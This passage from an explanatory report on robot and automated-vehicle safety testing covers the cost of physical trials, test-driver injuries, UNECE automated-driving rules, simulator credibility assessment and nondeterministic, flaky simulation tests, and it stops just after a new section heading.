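Each physical trial needs a robot, an operator and a room, and someone has to reset the scene afterwards. If we assume, for illustration, that each trial takes five minutes including the reset, the 3,000 warehouse runs would take one operator 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) recreated RoboArena's trials in a video simulator with 100 hours of graphics-processor time, though they needed the real results to check it. Their 4,186 trials lasted 30 seconds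 each, so a real arm would be in motion for only 35 hours. Staffing and resetting would therefore make up much of the cost of running the trials physically.

Mistakes also take more work to correct when the tests are physical. After finishing their evaluations, the Toyota team found an error in how they had prepared data for the broad training, which may have affected the results of the models that had no further training. Repeating a physical evaluation after such an error means staging every trial again on a robot that has worn a little since the first set, whereas repeating a simulated one takes only computer time. Even without an error, the results apply only to the trained versions tested, which the developers may replace within weeks.

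Rare failures are harder to detect. If a robot hurts someone once in 10,000 encounters, a programme of 1,800 trials has about an 84% chance of finishing without an injury, so developers could run a careful study and still have no warning. They could make failures more frequent by staging more dangerous encounters, but they would have to use dummies and then estimate how often such encounters happen in real use.

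### Injuries to test drivers

Physical testing can also injure the people doing it. In late August 2026, TechCrunch reported on injuries to people who sit in driverless cars during testing, ready to take over. Other outlets repeated the story into September, so the coverage all rests on one investigation of data from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025 from sudden braking and swerving in cars operated by Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company.

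Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 of the injuries in 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Hard braking caused most of them. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. The reported injuries include whiplash, sprains and back pain, and some happened at Waymo's service depots, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*.

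These figures don't give an injury rate. Gizmodo, citing TechCrunch, reports that injuries rose as the companies expanded to new cities and drove more test miles, but without the number of miles we can't tell whether testing became more dangerous per mile. OSHA's *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Data* is reported by employers, and only from workplaces that meet certain size and industry criteria, so the count could miss some injuries. OSHA's *Establishment Specific Injury and Illness Data* cautions that a recorded injury doesn't mean the employer or the worker was at fault.

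The injuries are a reason not to rely heavily on road testing, but they also show why some people insist on it. A simulated suite that scores only collisions would record a violent stop in front of a pedestrian as a success, even if the stop injured someone in the car. Engineers can add a deceleration limit to the simulator once they know about the problem, but in this case they learned about it from people's injuries.

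### A staged trial is also a model

A physical test shows what happened in the trial, but the trial is a simplified version of the robot's future work. Supporters of physical testing sometimes overlook this and treat the results as simply the truth. NIST describes its test apparatus as a "representation of tasks". The ramps represent rubble or rough ground, and someone judged 15 degrees to be a suitable slope.

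In a laboratory version of the warehouse test, engineers might push a dummy on a trolley out from behind a rack. The dummy won't look up, jump back, or step the wrong way when the robot swerves. A colleague could play the worker instead, but would know that the robot is coming and that someone has a hand on the emergency stop, and so wouldn't behave like a tired employee at the end of a shift. A simulator may be more realistic in this one respect, if its builders have good data on how people react.

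Physical trials also include fewer faults by default than the argument suggests. Laboratories tend to test robots that are new or well maintained, in rooms that may be clean and evenly lit, with a strong radio signal. Engineers can fit an old wheel or smear the lens, but then they are choosing which faults to include, as the builders of a simulator do.

Still, a physical trial has an advantage over any simulator, because engineers don't have to calculate what happens when the wheel, floor and dummy they have chosen meet, so it can reveal wheel slip that nobody predicted. But a trial can mislead them if the robot, surroundings or people differ from those in real use. Supervised field use reduces that difference by putting the robot among real people, but the engineers can't control what those people do, and a supervisor's presence may change how they behave. Even field trials end early in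 the robot's working life, and some faults are discovered only through recalls.

The table compares the four kinds of test. The entries are typical, and a particular test may do better or worse.

| | Simulation | Laboratory trial | Test track | Supervised field use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Engineers set every object and movement | Engineers place the objects and choose the lighting | Engineers control the dummies and other vehicles, but not the weather | Engineers choose the place and time, but not what people do |
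| Repeatability | Exact if the simulator is deterministic | Close, with matched starting positions | Close, within stated tolerances | Poor, since the same encounter rarely happens twice |
| Realism | Limited to what the builders modelled or the training data covered | Real robot and real contact, with props or briefed staff | Real vehicle and real braking, with dummies that don't react naturally | Real people and surroundings, with a supervisor present |
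| Danger | None to people | Low if staff keep clear of the moving robot | Some risk to drivers and crew | Risk to test drivers and the public |
| Cost | High to build and check, low per run | An operator and a reset for every trial | A track, a crew and special equipment | Vehicles and paid supervisors for every hour |
| Number of trials | Thousands or more; over 13,000 scenarios in Waymo's suite | Tens to thousands; 1,800 for the Toyota team | Usually tens or hundreds; about 70 scenarios before each new Waymo service | Many hours of use, but few dangerous encounters |

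## The case for requiring simulated, track and field evidence together

Waymo and the Toyota team already combine simulated and physical tests. People who hold the third view would require developers to do so. They would count a simulated result only for uses in which someone has checked the simulator against physical tests. They also want developers to keep monitoring the robot after release, in case the earlier tests missed something.

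Suppose the warehouse robot's developers have compared simulated braking with real stops on a dry floor, with the robot carrying bins of up to 20 kilograms. Simulated runs count as evidence only within those conditions, so even 100,000 runs with 40-kilogram bins don't count until engineers have measured some real stops with the heavier load. After delivery, the developers record near misses in their customers' warehouses. If real workers often step out faster than any simulated worker does, the developers have to widen the range of simulated speeds and run the suite again.

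*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) shows how track, road and simulated tests can be combined. It applies to systems that help with steering and braking while a human driver stays responsible. It comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries outside Europe also use. On a track, testers first check whether the system responds as the manufacturer has declared, for instance to a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 kilometres per hour. They then change the dummy's size, speed or angle to see whether the system still behaves reasonably. Next they drive the car in ordinary traffic on a route that the approval authority chooses, but they don't have to look for dangerous situations. The manufacturer must supply further evidence for other relevant situations, and this can come from simulation.

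### From 1,294 simulated cases to 23 track runs

Fremont and colleagues' study of the hesitating pedestrian was an early demonstration of how to combine simulated and track tests. They wrote the scenario in Scenic, a programming language in which a short program describes a range of situations and how likely each one is. They wrote the safety rule in formal logic as G(distance > 2.5 m), where G means "at every moment". A tool called VerifAI drew test cases from the range, ran them and recorded the margin for each. The margin is the smallest distance in the run minus 2.5 metres, so unlike a pass or fail verdict, it shows which passes were close.

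The team built the simulated junction from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs of a real one at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. From the 1,294 simulated cases, they chose seven to run at the real junction: two that had broken the rule, three that had passed but lay close to failures, and two that had passed with only safe cases around them. Only 2% of the simulated cases failed, so a random choice of seven would have had about an 87% chance of including no failures (0.98^7).

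Even for this small selection, eight people spent half a day setting up the car and a motorised dummy, and about 25 runs took another half-day. The equipment couldn't start the dummy automatically after a set delay, so someone started a timer when the car moved off and released the dummy by hand.

| Verdict in simulation | Test cases | Track runs | Track runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
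| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with safe cases around it | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The track results therefore matched the simulator's in 5 of 8 runs of the unsafe cases (62.5%) and in 14 of 15 runs of the safe ones (93.3%). The one mismatch among the safe cases is more worrying than those among the unsafe ones. The simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real one came within 1.94 metres. In another run, the real car passed the test by only 29 centimetres, although the case had looked comfortably safe in simulation.

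These percentages come from one junction and seven hand-picked cases, so they don't show how often the simulator was right across all 1,294. The simulator also wasn't responsible for every difference. In five track runs of one test case, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, and the hand-released dummy may explain some of that spread. The team fed the timings recorded on the track back into the simulator to separate the two sources of error. The simulated and real paths still differed. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly.

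Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was good enough for choosing track tests but too inaccurate to give guarantees about the real car. The track recordings helped them suggest causes for the six unsafe runs. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four other runs it switched between giving way and going first, and in one it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk round the car. The team had no evidence from public roads, so they covered only two of the three kinds of test.

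### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted two parallel sets of rules for vehicles that do all the driving themselves. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals. A global technical regulation covers countries with other systems, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Supporters include Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

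Countries still issue their own approvals for driverless cars within the common framework, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In January, the US road safety agency, NHTSA (2026), asked for public comments on the draft rules, including on how the US position could relate to future domestic action. A Chinese representative told UNECE's working party that China's national regulation builds on the global text and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects the documents behind vehicle rules.

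Under the rules, a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling dangers throughout the driving system's life. It also has to write a safety case made up of claims, arguments and supporting evidence, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). One claim might be that the car gives way to pedestrians who hesitate halfway across. The evidence could be simulated runs, track runs with a dummy and records of road driving. The manufacturer would then explain why the hesitations in those tests cover the ones the car will meet in service. Overall, it has to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

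Each test environment has to meet credibility criteria, which for a simulator means being checked against physical data. Test tracks need scrutiny too, as Fremont and colleagues' use of a hand-released dummy shows.

After release, manufacturers must monitor and report how the vehicles perform, and the vehicles must record safety-relevant data. How much this reveals depends on what counts as reportable. The driver-assistance rule defines a "safety-critical occurrence" as a collision that happens while the system is switched on and in which someone needs medical help or a device such as an airbag goes off. The sudden stops that gave test drivers whiplash would not meet that definition if the car hit nothing, although the rule also has a broader category of safety-related occurrences.

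### What a benchmark score is worth in law

Under these duties, a high benchmark score isn't enough to win approval. In March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass or fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the global regulation doesn't prescribe a single performance threshold. A manufacturer that scores 95% on a public suite can cite the score to support a claim, but must also explain what the suite covers, why the simulator is accurate enough, and what happened in the other 5%.

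The EU already had its own approval rule for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which also leaves much to the manufacturer. According to *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* by Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), the regulation gives one death per ten million hours of operation as a possible safety target but lets the manufacturer choose and justify a different measure. No practical number of track runs could demonstrate such a low rate directly, so the manufacturer has to build an argument from several kinds of evidence.

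Because manufacturers are free to submit different scenarios, measures and tolerances, an outsider may not be able to tell which of two cars is safer. A fixed test would make that comparison easier, but it might suit neither car if one carries passengers through a city at night and the other moves goods around a port.

### Confirmatory tests

The authority or assessor can run confirmatory tests to check the manufacturer's evidence. GlobalAutoRegs records two proposals from April 2026 that differed on how the guidance should describe these tests. The European Commission proposed that assessors could choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the operating conditions, meaning the places, weather, speeds and users for which the vehicle is meant to be safe. Assessors could also run the tests virtually if the simulator was suitable. The engineering body SAE wanted to define the purpose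 as verifying the accuracy of the manufacturer's tests, except for road tests, which nobody can repeat precisely.

A virtual confirmatory test is cheap and could expose a manufacturer that had reported only its good results. But if the assessor uses the manufacturer's own simulator, an error in the simulated brakes will affect both sets of results. Only a physical test or an independently built simulator could reveal the error. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a June 2026 proposal to amend the global regulation, the detailed provisions on track tests apply "when confirmatory track testing is conducted or required", so an assessor may not always have to run a track test. The rules may therefore require less independent physical testing than the strictest supporters of this view want.

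### When the rules take effect

Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. The formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote.

The guidance on applying the rules will probably arrive later. In September 2026, the working party sent forward a revised draft for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The draft covers simulator credibility, so manufacturers may have to prepare their first safety cases before the guidance is final.

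### How a credibility assessment works

A credibility assessment examines the simulator, not the robot's learned policy. UNECE describes one in an annex to the driver-assistance rule, phrased as recommendations. Ciuffo and colleagues' guidance for fully automated vehicles is longer and also voluntary. It borrows heavily from aerospace, where engineers have more experience of using simulated results in safety decisions. The warehouse robot can serve as an example of the method.

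The developers begin by writing down what they will use the simulator for and what it leaves out. If they use it only to get to know the robot, its results don't count towards approval. They can also use it to pick critical cases for physical tests, as Fremont and colleagues did. The most demanding use is to replace some or all of the physical tests. The simulator needs more checking the more the decision relies on it and the more harm a wrong answer could do. A simulator that estimates battery life needs far less checking than one that provides the only evidence that the robot won't crush someone's foot.

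Engineers check that the software calculates what its designers intended, for example by running a case with a known answer. A robot that brakes from 2 metres per second at a steady 1 metre per second squared should stop after exactly 2 metres, so a result of 2.1 metres points to an error. Simulators advance in small time steps, and engineers shorten the steps until the result stops changing. They also vary each input slightly to see how much it affects the result. If a small change in floor grip alters the stopping distance far more than a small change in the weight of the bin, they need to measure the grip more carefully. A simulator can pass all these checks and still be unrealistic, because the designers may have chosen the wrong equations.

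To find out, the developers compare it with the real robot. They should use different scenarios from those they used to tune the simulator, and decide in advance what to measure and how large a difference they will accept. They stage each scenario physically, line up the real and simulated recordings in time, and calculate the error. A common measure is the root mean square error:

RMSE = √[(1/N) × Σ(simulated value − real value)²]

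Here N is the number of moments compared. Suppose the simulated robot's position is perfect at 99 moments and wrong by 1 metre at the hundredth. The RMSE is only 0.1 metres, but the largest single error is 1 metre, twice the half-metre separation that the warehouse rule is meant to protect. Ciuffo and colleagues list both measures, and for a safety limit the largest error is often more useful.

They also suggest standard statistical tests for repeated runs. These tests assume that the simulator is accurate unless the data strongly contradict it. Three noisy physical runs seldom will, so a developer who runs fewer physical tests is more likely to pass. Regulators could avoid this by requiring the developer to show that the simulator's error is smaller than a stated amount.

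There is no standard tolerance for differences between simulated and physical test results. Ciuffo and colleagues consider it practically impossible to set meaningful thresholds for every kind of simulator, so each manufacturer has to propose and justify its own. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a comparison of simulated and physical tests at Volvo Cars, using a representative subset of scenarios.

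### Staying within the tested range

A good match between simulated and real results applies only to the range of conditions the developers compared. Ciuffo and colleagues want manufacturers to state that range and say how far the intended use goes beyond it. They recommend checking the simulated sensors, brakes and surroundings separately as well as together, because accurate parts give engineers some reason to trust the simulator a little outside the range.

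One grading scheme in their guidance gives the lowest grade to models that only fit recorded data and have no basis in physics, because such models may be wrong in conditions the recordings don't include. Google DeepMind's video simulator would presumably get a low grade on this point, however lifelike its images are. It can still be useful, but its developers would need to compare it with physical results for each new kind of use.

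Retraining a learned policy can take a robot outside the range in which the simulator was compared with the real robot, even if the simulator hasn't changed. For example, a warehouse robot's old policy might always have braked gently, while the new one swerves at full speed. The earlier comparison covered only gentle stops, so engineers have to check how the real wheels grip in a swerve before the new policy's simulated runs can count as evidence.

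### Uncertainty, staff and versions

The developers also estimate how far the simulator's results could be off. Some of the uncertainty comes from real variation, such as differences in how fast workers walk, which more measurements won't remove. The rest comes from not knowing something, such as how much grip a particular customer's floor has, and measurements can reduce it. Engineers draw values for these quantities from their plausible ranges, run the simulator many times, and see how much the results vary.

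UNECE expects manufacturers to add a safety margin that reflects this uncertainty. If simulated distances could be wrong by 20 centimetres, for example, the robot might have to stay at least 70 centimetres from the worker in the simulator to support a claim that it stays at least half a metre away in the warehouse.

Staff can misuse even a good simulator, so the manufacturer documents the training of those who check it and those who run tests with it. Ciuffo and colleagues include learning to recognise unrealistic results in this training. Outside scrutiny of staff expertise is weak, because UNECE recommends that assessors not substitute their own judgement of it for the manufacturer's.

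Version control links every result to the simulator version, settings and data that produced it. Without it, an update to the physics software could change the robot's failure rate, and the developers might attribute the change to their new policy. UNECE also recommends that simulators with random elements still allow deterministic reruns, which engineers need to replay a test exactly. Earlier checks may still apply after a minor update, but a major one requires new comparisons.

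The manufacturer collects all this in a document that UNECE calls a simulation handbook. The assessor audits it and may test the complete simulator. If the simulated and physical results don't match well enough, the assessor can ask the manufacturer to repeat either set of tests, and the manufacturer has to explain the difference.

All this is expensive, and a small robot maker without Google DeepMind's resources might decide that doing only physical tests would be cheaper. Regulators also still have technical choices to make as they work on extending virtual testing to other vehicle rules. *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) reports that most participants at a May 2026 workshop wanted to reuse the approach from the automated-driving rules, but they had yet to agree on credibility levels and safety margins. The workshop feedback was also that virtual testing should remain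 an alternative to physical testing.

Combining simulated, track and field evidence doesn't guarantee that the tests are independent. The same engineers may choose the simulated scenarios, the track tests and the claims in the safety case. If none of them thinks of a worker crouching to tie a shoelace, that case will be missing from all three. Monitoring in real warehouses may eventually reveal it, but only after the robot has started working among people.

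### Arms, mobile robots and humanoids

Other robots come under machinery law and industrial standards. In the EU, the Machinery Regulation of 2023 is due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess machines in which a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. It is debatable whether that phrase covers a policy whose parameters stay fixed after training. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the manufacturer's technical file must also describe testing and validation where appropriate. This could include simulated tests, but the regulation has no equivalent of the detailed credibility assessment for vehicles.

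Under ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots (revised in 2025), an arm's safety usually depends on protective functions separate from the learned policy. A sensor may slow or stop the arm when someone comes near, or a controller may limit its force. Engineers can measure the force of a contact on the real robot. If the protective function works, the policy can make a bad decision without injuring anyone, so the policy's simulated failure rate matters less. This separation works less well when the arm is holding something dangerous, such as a knife or a pan of hot oil.

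Cutting the power works worst as a safety measure for humanoids, because a two-legged robot that loses power can fall on the person the cutoff was meant to protect. ISO has been preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance. If a learned policy does the balancing, it becomes part of the safety system, and the manufacturer needs evidence about how it behaves when someone bumps into the robot or the floor is slippery. Engineers could simulate thousands of such falls, but they would still have to push over some real robots to check whether they fall the same way as the simulated ones.

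## Does the same scenario give the same result?

An engineer who replays a failed run expects it to fail again. If the simulated worker reaches the robot a tenth of a second later on the second attempt, the failure may disappear, and the engineer can't tell whether the repair or the change in timing removed it.

Repeatable results can still be inaccurate. If a simulator gives a dusty floor too much grip, the simulated robot might stop 10 centimetres short of the worker in all of a thousand reruns, when the real robot would hit them. Rerunning the scenario won't reveal that error, but a credibility assessment should. Simulated stopping distances may also be right on average but vary so much between runs that a single run proves little.

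### Where the variation comes from

Many driving simulators run on game engines, whose developers care more about smooth play than about getting identical results from repeated runs. Chance and colleagues reviewed the possible causes of variation between runs in these engines, then measured their effect.

A game engine may set the length of each simulated time step to the time it took to produce the previous frame. This keeps the game smooth on any computer, but a busy computer takes longer steps. A robot moving at 2 metres per second covers 4 centimetres in a step of 0.02 seconds and 10 centimetres in one of 0.05, so the simulator may register a contact in a different place or miss a brief one. Developers can prevent this by fixing the length of the step.

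Even then, the order of the work within each step can vary between runs. The simulator splits its work into threads that run side by side, such as one that moves the worker and one that computes the robot's sensor readings. If nothing forces one thread to wait for the other, the robot may sense the worker's old position in one run and the new position in the next.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total, because it rounds each intermediate result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The rounding is repeatable as long as the order stays the same, so Chance and colleagues don't count it as a cause of varying results in itself. But a graphics processor may add thousands of numbers in parallel, in whatever order they arrive, so the total can differ slightly between runs. Even a tiny difference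 can change the robot's path if the policy is close to switching between passing a worker on the left and on the right.

Other programs on the same computer compete for processor time and can change which thread finishes first. A suite may therefore give different results when a server runs eight simulations at once instead of one.

Simulated people also need a route, which game engines commonly find with an algorithm called A*. When two routes round a rack are equally good, the algorithm has to choose between them. If it chooses by the order in which it stored the routes, the result is repeatable until a software update changes that order. If it chooses at random without a fixed seed, the worker may come round different ends of the rack in different runs.

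Robot software has its own timing problems. Many robots use ROS, the Robot Operating System, to pass messages between programs such as the policy and the motor controller. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) lists delays in these messages among the reasons its simulated rover behaved differently from run to run.

### Variation in the policy and in generated worlds

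A policy can behave differently from run to run even in a perfectly repeatable simulator. Some policies compute probabilities for several actions and draw one at random, while others start from random noise and refine it into a movement. Fixing the random seed usually makes these random draws repeatable on the same software and hardware.

The policy's computing time is harder to control. A neural network steers Valle and colleagues' rover from camera images, and the time it needs for each image depends on what else the computer is doing. If the network finishes late, the rover has travelled farther and the next image shows a different view. The rover could therefore take a different route even if the network always produced the same output for the same image.

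Developers can remove this variation by pausing the simulator until the policy responds. But a real warehouse keeps moving while the policy computes, and the pause hides the difference in speed between a policy that responds in half a second and one that responds in a twentieth of a second. A fairer test applies each action after a delay measured on the robot's own computer. Engineers can keep the delay constant or draw it from the measured range with a recorded seed.

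Video models such as the one Google DeepMind used as a simulator add more variation because they sample each future. Given the same camera images and the same planned movement, the model might generate a worker who stops in one run and walks on in another. A fixed seed can reproduce one of those futures as long as the policy doesn't change. After retraining, the robot moves differently, and the generated worker may also behave differently for reasons unrelated to the robot, which weakens a paired test of the old and new policies. In a conventional simulator, the worker can follow the same script in both runs.

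### Six tests in CARLA

Chance and colleagues measured how much variation the open-source driving simulator CARLA introduces when the same scenario is repeated. They used version 0.9.6, so their 2021 figures don't describe current versions. They staged six encounters at a T-junction and ran each 1,000 times with a fixed time step. Every car and pedestrian followed a set route, with no driving policy involved, so the variation came from the simulator and the computer.

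They recorded all positions every tenth of a second and calculated the standard deviation across the repeats, which measures how far runs typically lie from their average. The result for each encounter is the largest standard deviation of any car or pedestrian at any moment. They set a tolerance of 1 centimetre because 1 metre would be too loose to distinguish a collision from a near miss, and trivial computing differences would exceed a billionth of a millimetre.

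| Encounter | Largest deviation in all data | Largest deviation with machine load at or under 75% and data after a collision dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | Almost zero |
| Two pedestrians, no collision | Almost zero | Almost zero |
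| Two pedestrians collide | Almost zero | Almost zero |

The team ran other programs to load the computer up to about 95% of its capacity. When the cars didn't collide with anything, their deviation exceeded the tolerance only above 75% load. When there were collisions, the cars' paths varied between runs even on a lightly loaded machine. About five seconds after one car hit the pedestrian, the path of the other car, which had touched nothing, also began to vary. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation at 75% load but didn't remove it.

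With both restrictions, every encounter was within the tolerance, though the collision between two cars only just passed. Dropping the data from after a collision matters little if the developers only want to know whether the robot touches anyone, but it's a serious loss if they want to know whether the robot then backs off or keeps pushing, which affects how badly it hurts the person.

In a pilot, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost exactly, and three were off by about 10 centimetres or more. If we treat those three as exactly 10 centimetres off and the rest as perfect, the average deviation is 0.03 centimetres (3 × 10 / 1,000), far inside the tolerance. The standard deviation is only about 0.55 centimetres, so a simulator that occasionally goes badly wrong could also pass on the measure in the table. Developers should therefore check the largest deviation in any single run. They also need enough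 repeats, because at that rate a batch of 100 runs has about a 74% chance (0.997^100) of containing no bad runs.

### How often the verdict changes

A shift in position doesn't always change a test's verdict. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin looked at test results as well as positions. Using CARLA 0.9.15 and the learned driving policy TransFuser++, they ran each of Bench2Drive's 220 routes ten times without changing anything. On 96 routes (43.6%), the violation count for at least one rule differed between runs. This is a broad definition of a flaky test, since one collision in the first run and two in the next would count.

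In one run of a motorway route, a neighbouring car pulled ahead and cut in, causing a crash that stopped the test car. In another run of the same route, the neighbouring car was still behind when it cut in, and the test car recovered from a gentler collision and finished the route.

The runs differed in at least one detail on all 220 routes. On 217 of them, the difference appeared within the first three sensor readings, so Osikowicz and colleagues suspect the cause is how CARLA sets up a scenario. Fixing the setup might make many of the tests repeatable. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave varying results, but the two simulators' results aren't directly comparable because the MetaDrive tests used a different policy and had no pedestrians.

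Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, also counted tests whose verdict changed between pass and fail. They combined two simulators and four driving programs into five set-ups and ran each test ten times. The verdict on each set-up's least stable rule changed in 1%, 6%, 16%, 40% and 74% of tests. The 1% and 74% figures came from the same simulator, BeamNG, with the same driving program. In the 1% set-up, the car only had to keep its lane on an empty road, while the 74% set-up included other traffic. Developers therefore can't assume that a simulator's published flakiness figure applies to their own test suite.

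When engineers run a suite automatically after every software change, flaky tests can hold up a release without revealing any fault in the robot's software, as *SensoDat* (2024) points out. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1% to 5% of its tests that were flaky. Doing this in a safety suite is risky, because a test may be flaky precisely when the robot only just misses the person.

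Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one with physically impossible events, in which the streets disappeared. In several others, the car hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in the rest, which could happen on a real road. A single run can also miss a failure. With a driving program called Pylot, running each test once revealed 19 tests in which the car hit or almost hit another vehicle, while running each test ten times revealed 66.

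Another option, described in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), is to run each test case in two simulators and trust the verdict more when both give the same one. However, both simulators could share the same error.

### What simulator makers guarantee

Robotics simulator developers promise deterministic results only under certain conditions. MuJoCo's developers guarantee identical results only for the same version on the same type of machine. Engineers who restart a MuJoCo simulation partway through also have to restore the physics solver's last solution, which the solver uses as a starting guess. If they restore only positions and speeds, the next step may differ slightly.

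Nvidia gives a similar guarantee for Isaac Lab, its framework for training robots in simulation, when every object is rigid. The guarantee doesn't cover cloth and other soft materials, which would matter if a test had the robot brush against a worker's sleeve. Newton, a newer physics engine that runs on graphics processors, can use a version of MuJoCo called MuJoCo Warp. Its developers have warned that two runs of the same code may differ slightly, because parallel operations don't always finish in the same order.

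### Isolating an intermittent failure

Engineers can shorten a long failed run with delta debugging. They remove part of the test, run the rest, and leave that part out if the failure still occurs, repeating this until they can remove nothing more. They normally judge each removal from a single run. If the test is flaky, the failure may vanish by chance, and they then keep a part that is irrelevant to the failure.

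Valle and colleagues instead run the shortened test 30 times. One statistical test checks whether it fails about as often as the original, and another checks whether it fails in the same way, for instance by leaving the track at the same bend. This takes a long time, so they also developed a faster version that runs each shortened test once and does the 30 runs only when the failure seems to have vanished or a result needs confirming.

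They tried both versions on the rover, which had to stay on three simulated tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits, and on software that assigns lifts to waiting passengers. The lift simulator is deterministic, but the software searches for good assignments partly at random, so its results vary too. In both systems, the shortened tests reproduced the failure more often than the originals did. With the faster version, the median reproduction rate was 100% on two of the rover's tracks and above 80% on the third.

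Valle and colleagues suggest that accidental differences accumulate at every step of a run, so a shorter run has fewer of them. In the warehouse, an engineer might cut a three-minute run to the few seconds before the worker steps out. The shortened test makes the fault easier to find, but how often it fails does not measure the robot's failure rate, because the engineer trimmed the run to make the robot fail.

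### Checking the warehouse suite

Before the warehouse developers rely on their 3,000 runs, they can measure how repeatable the suite is. They record the versions of the simulator, policy, graphics driver and operating system, and fix every seed, including the policy's sampling seed. They also fix the time step, make the simulator apply each action after a set delay, and close unnecessary programs. If they plan to run eight simulations at once, they should check repeatability under that load.

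The warehouse developers then rerun unchanged test cases. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each. The developers could take one test case from each of their 60 scenarios and run it ten times, for 600 runs. If three runs in a thousand deviate, as in the CARLA pilot, 600 runs have about an 84% chance of including at least one that does. For the most important cases, Chance and colleagues advise engineers to keep increasing the number of repeats tenfold until they are confident that the variation will stay within the tolerance.

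For each test case, the developers compare the robot's speed and its distance from the worker at every moment across the ten runs. They note the largest difference between any two runs. They also compare the verdicts case by case, not just the suite's total.

The tolerance depends on the safety limit. In the warehouse, a robot moving faster than 0.3 metres per second must stay at least half a metre from the worker. If distances differ by up to 2 centimetres between reruns, a robot that stays 80 centimetres away will still pass, but one that comes within 51 centimetres at that speed could come within 49 on a rerun and fail. Speed also needs a margin, because a robot 40 centimetres from the worker passes at 0.29 metres per second and fails at 0.31. If distances differed by 30 centimetres, so many cases would be in doubt that the developers would have to fix the simulation first.

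The developers flag every case whose verdict changes between runs and keep it in the suite while an engineer looks for the cause. They shouldn't rerun it until it passes, because a case that fails half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Even ten passes in a row don't prove that a case is stable, since one that fails 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of passing all ten (0.9^10). To estimate a failure rate, the developers need to choose the number of reruns in advance and count every result.

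Developers may be able to avoid some reruns by predicting which cases are flaky. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to do this from a single run. Their F1 scores, which penalise both false alarms and missed cases, were between 82% and 96%. Developers who used these classifiers to choose which cases to rerun would still miss some flaky ones.

### Whether accidental variation is useful

Some developers may welcome the variation. Real workers never step out at the same instant, so a policy that hits someone in two reruns out of ten may have a real weakness that a single deterministic run would have missed. The increase from 19 to 66 detected failures reported by Amini and colleagues supports this argument.

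But developers can get the same benefit from variation they choose. They can draw the worker's timing from a range based on observations of real workers, and vary the sensor noise and the policy's delay, all from a recorded seed. If seed 17 produces a collision, an engineer can replay it as often as the repair requires. Seeds cannot reproduce a collision that happened because two threads finished in an unusual order.

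Accidental variation also depends on things unrelated to the warehouse, such as how busy the server is. If the developers move the suite to a less busy computer, the failure rate may fall even though the robot and the workers are the same.

An accidental failure is still worth following up. An engineer can compare its log with those of the passing runs and turn whatever differed into a parameter of the scenario. For example, if the robot hit a worker who stepped out 0.2 seconds later than usual, the engineer can add that delay to the range of starting times and test it deliberately.

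## How many runs are needed, and what they prove

Even if the warehouse suite is repeatable and none of its 3,000 runs ends in a safety failure, the robot could be unsafe, because a test of that size can miss rare failures. The developers can, however, calculate how high the failure rate could be before a clean result would be surprising.

### When no run fails

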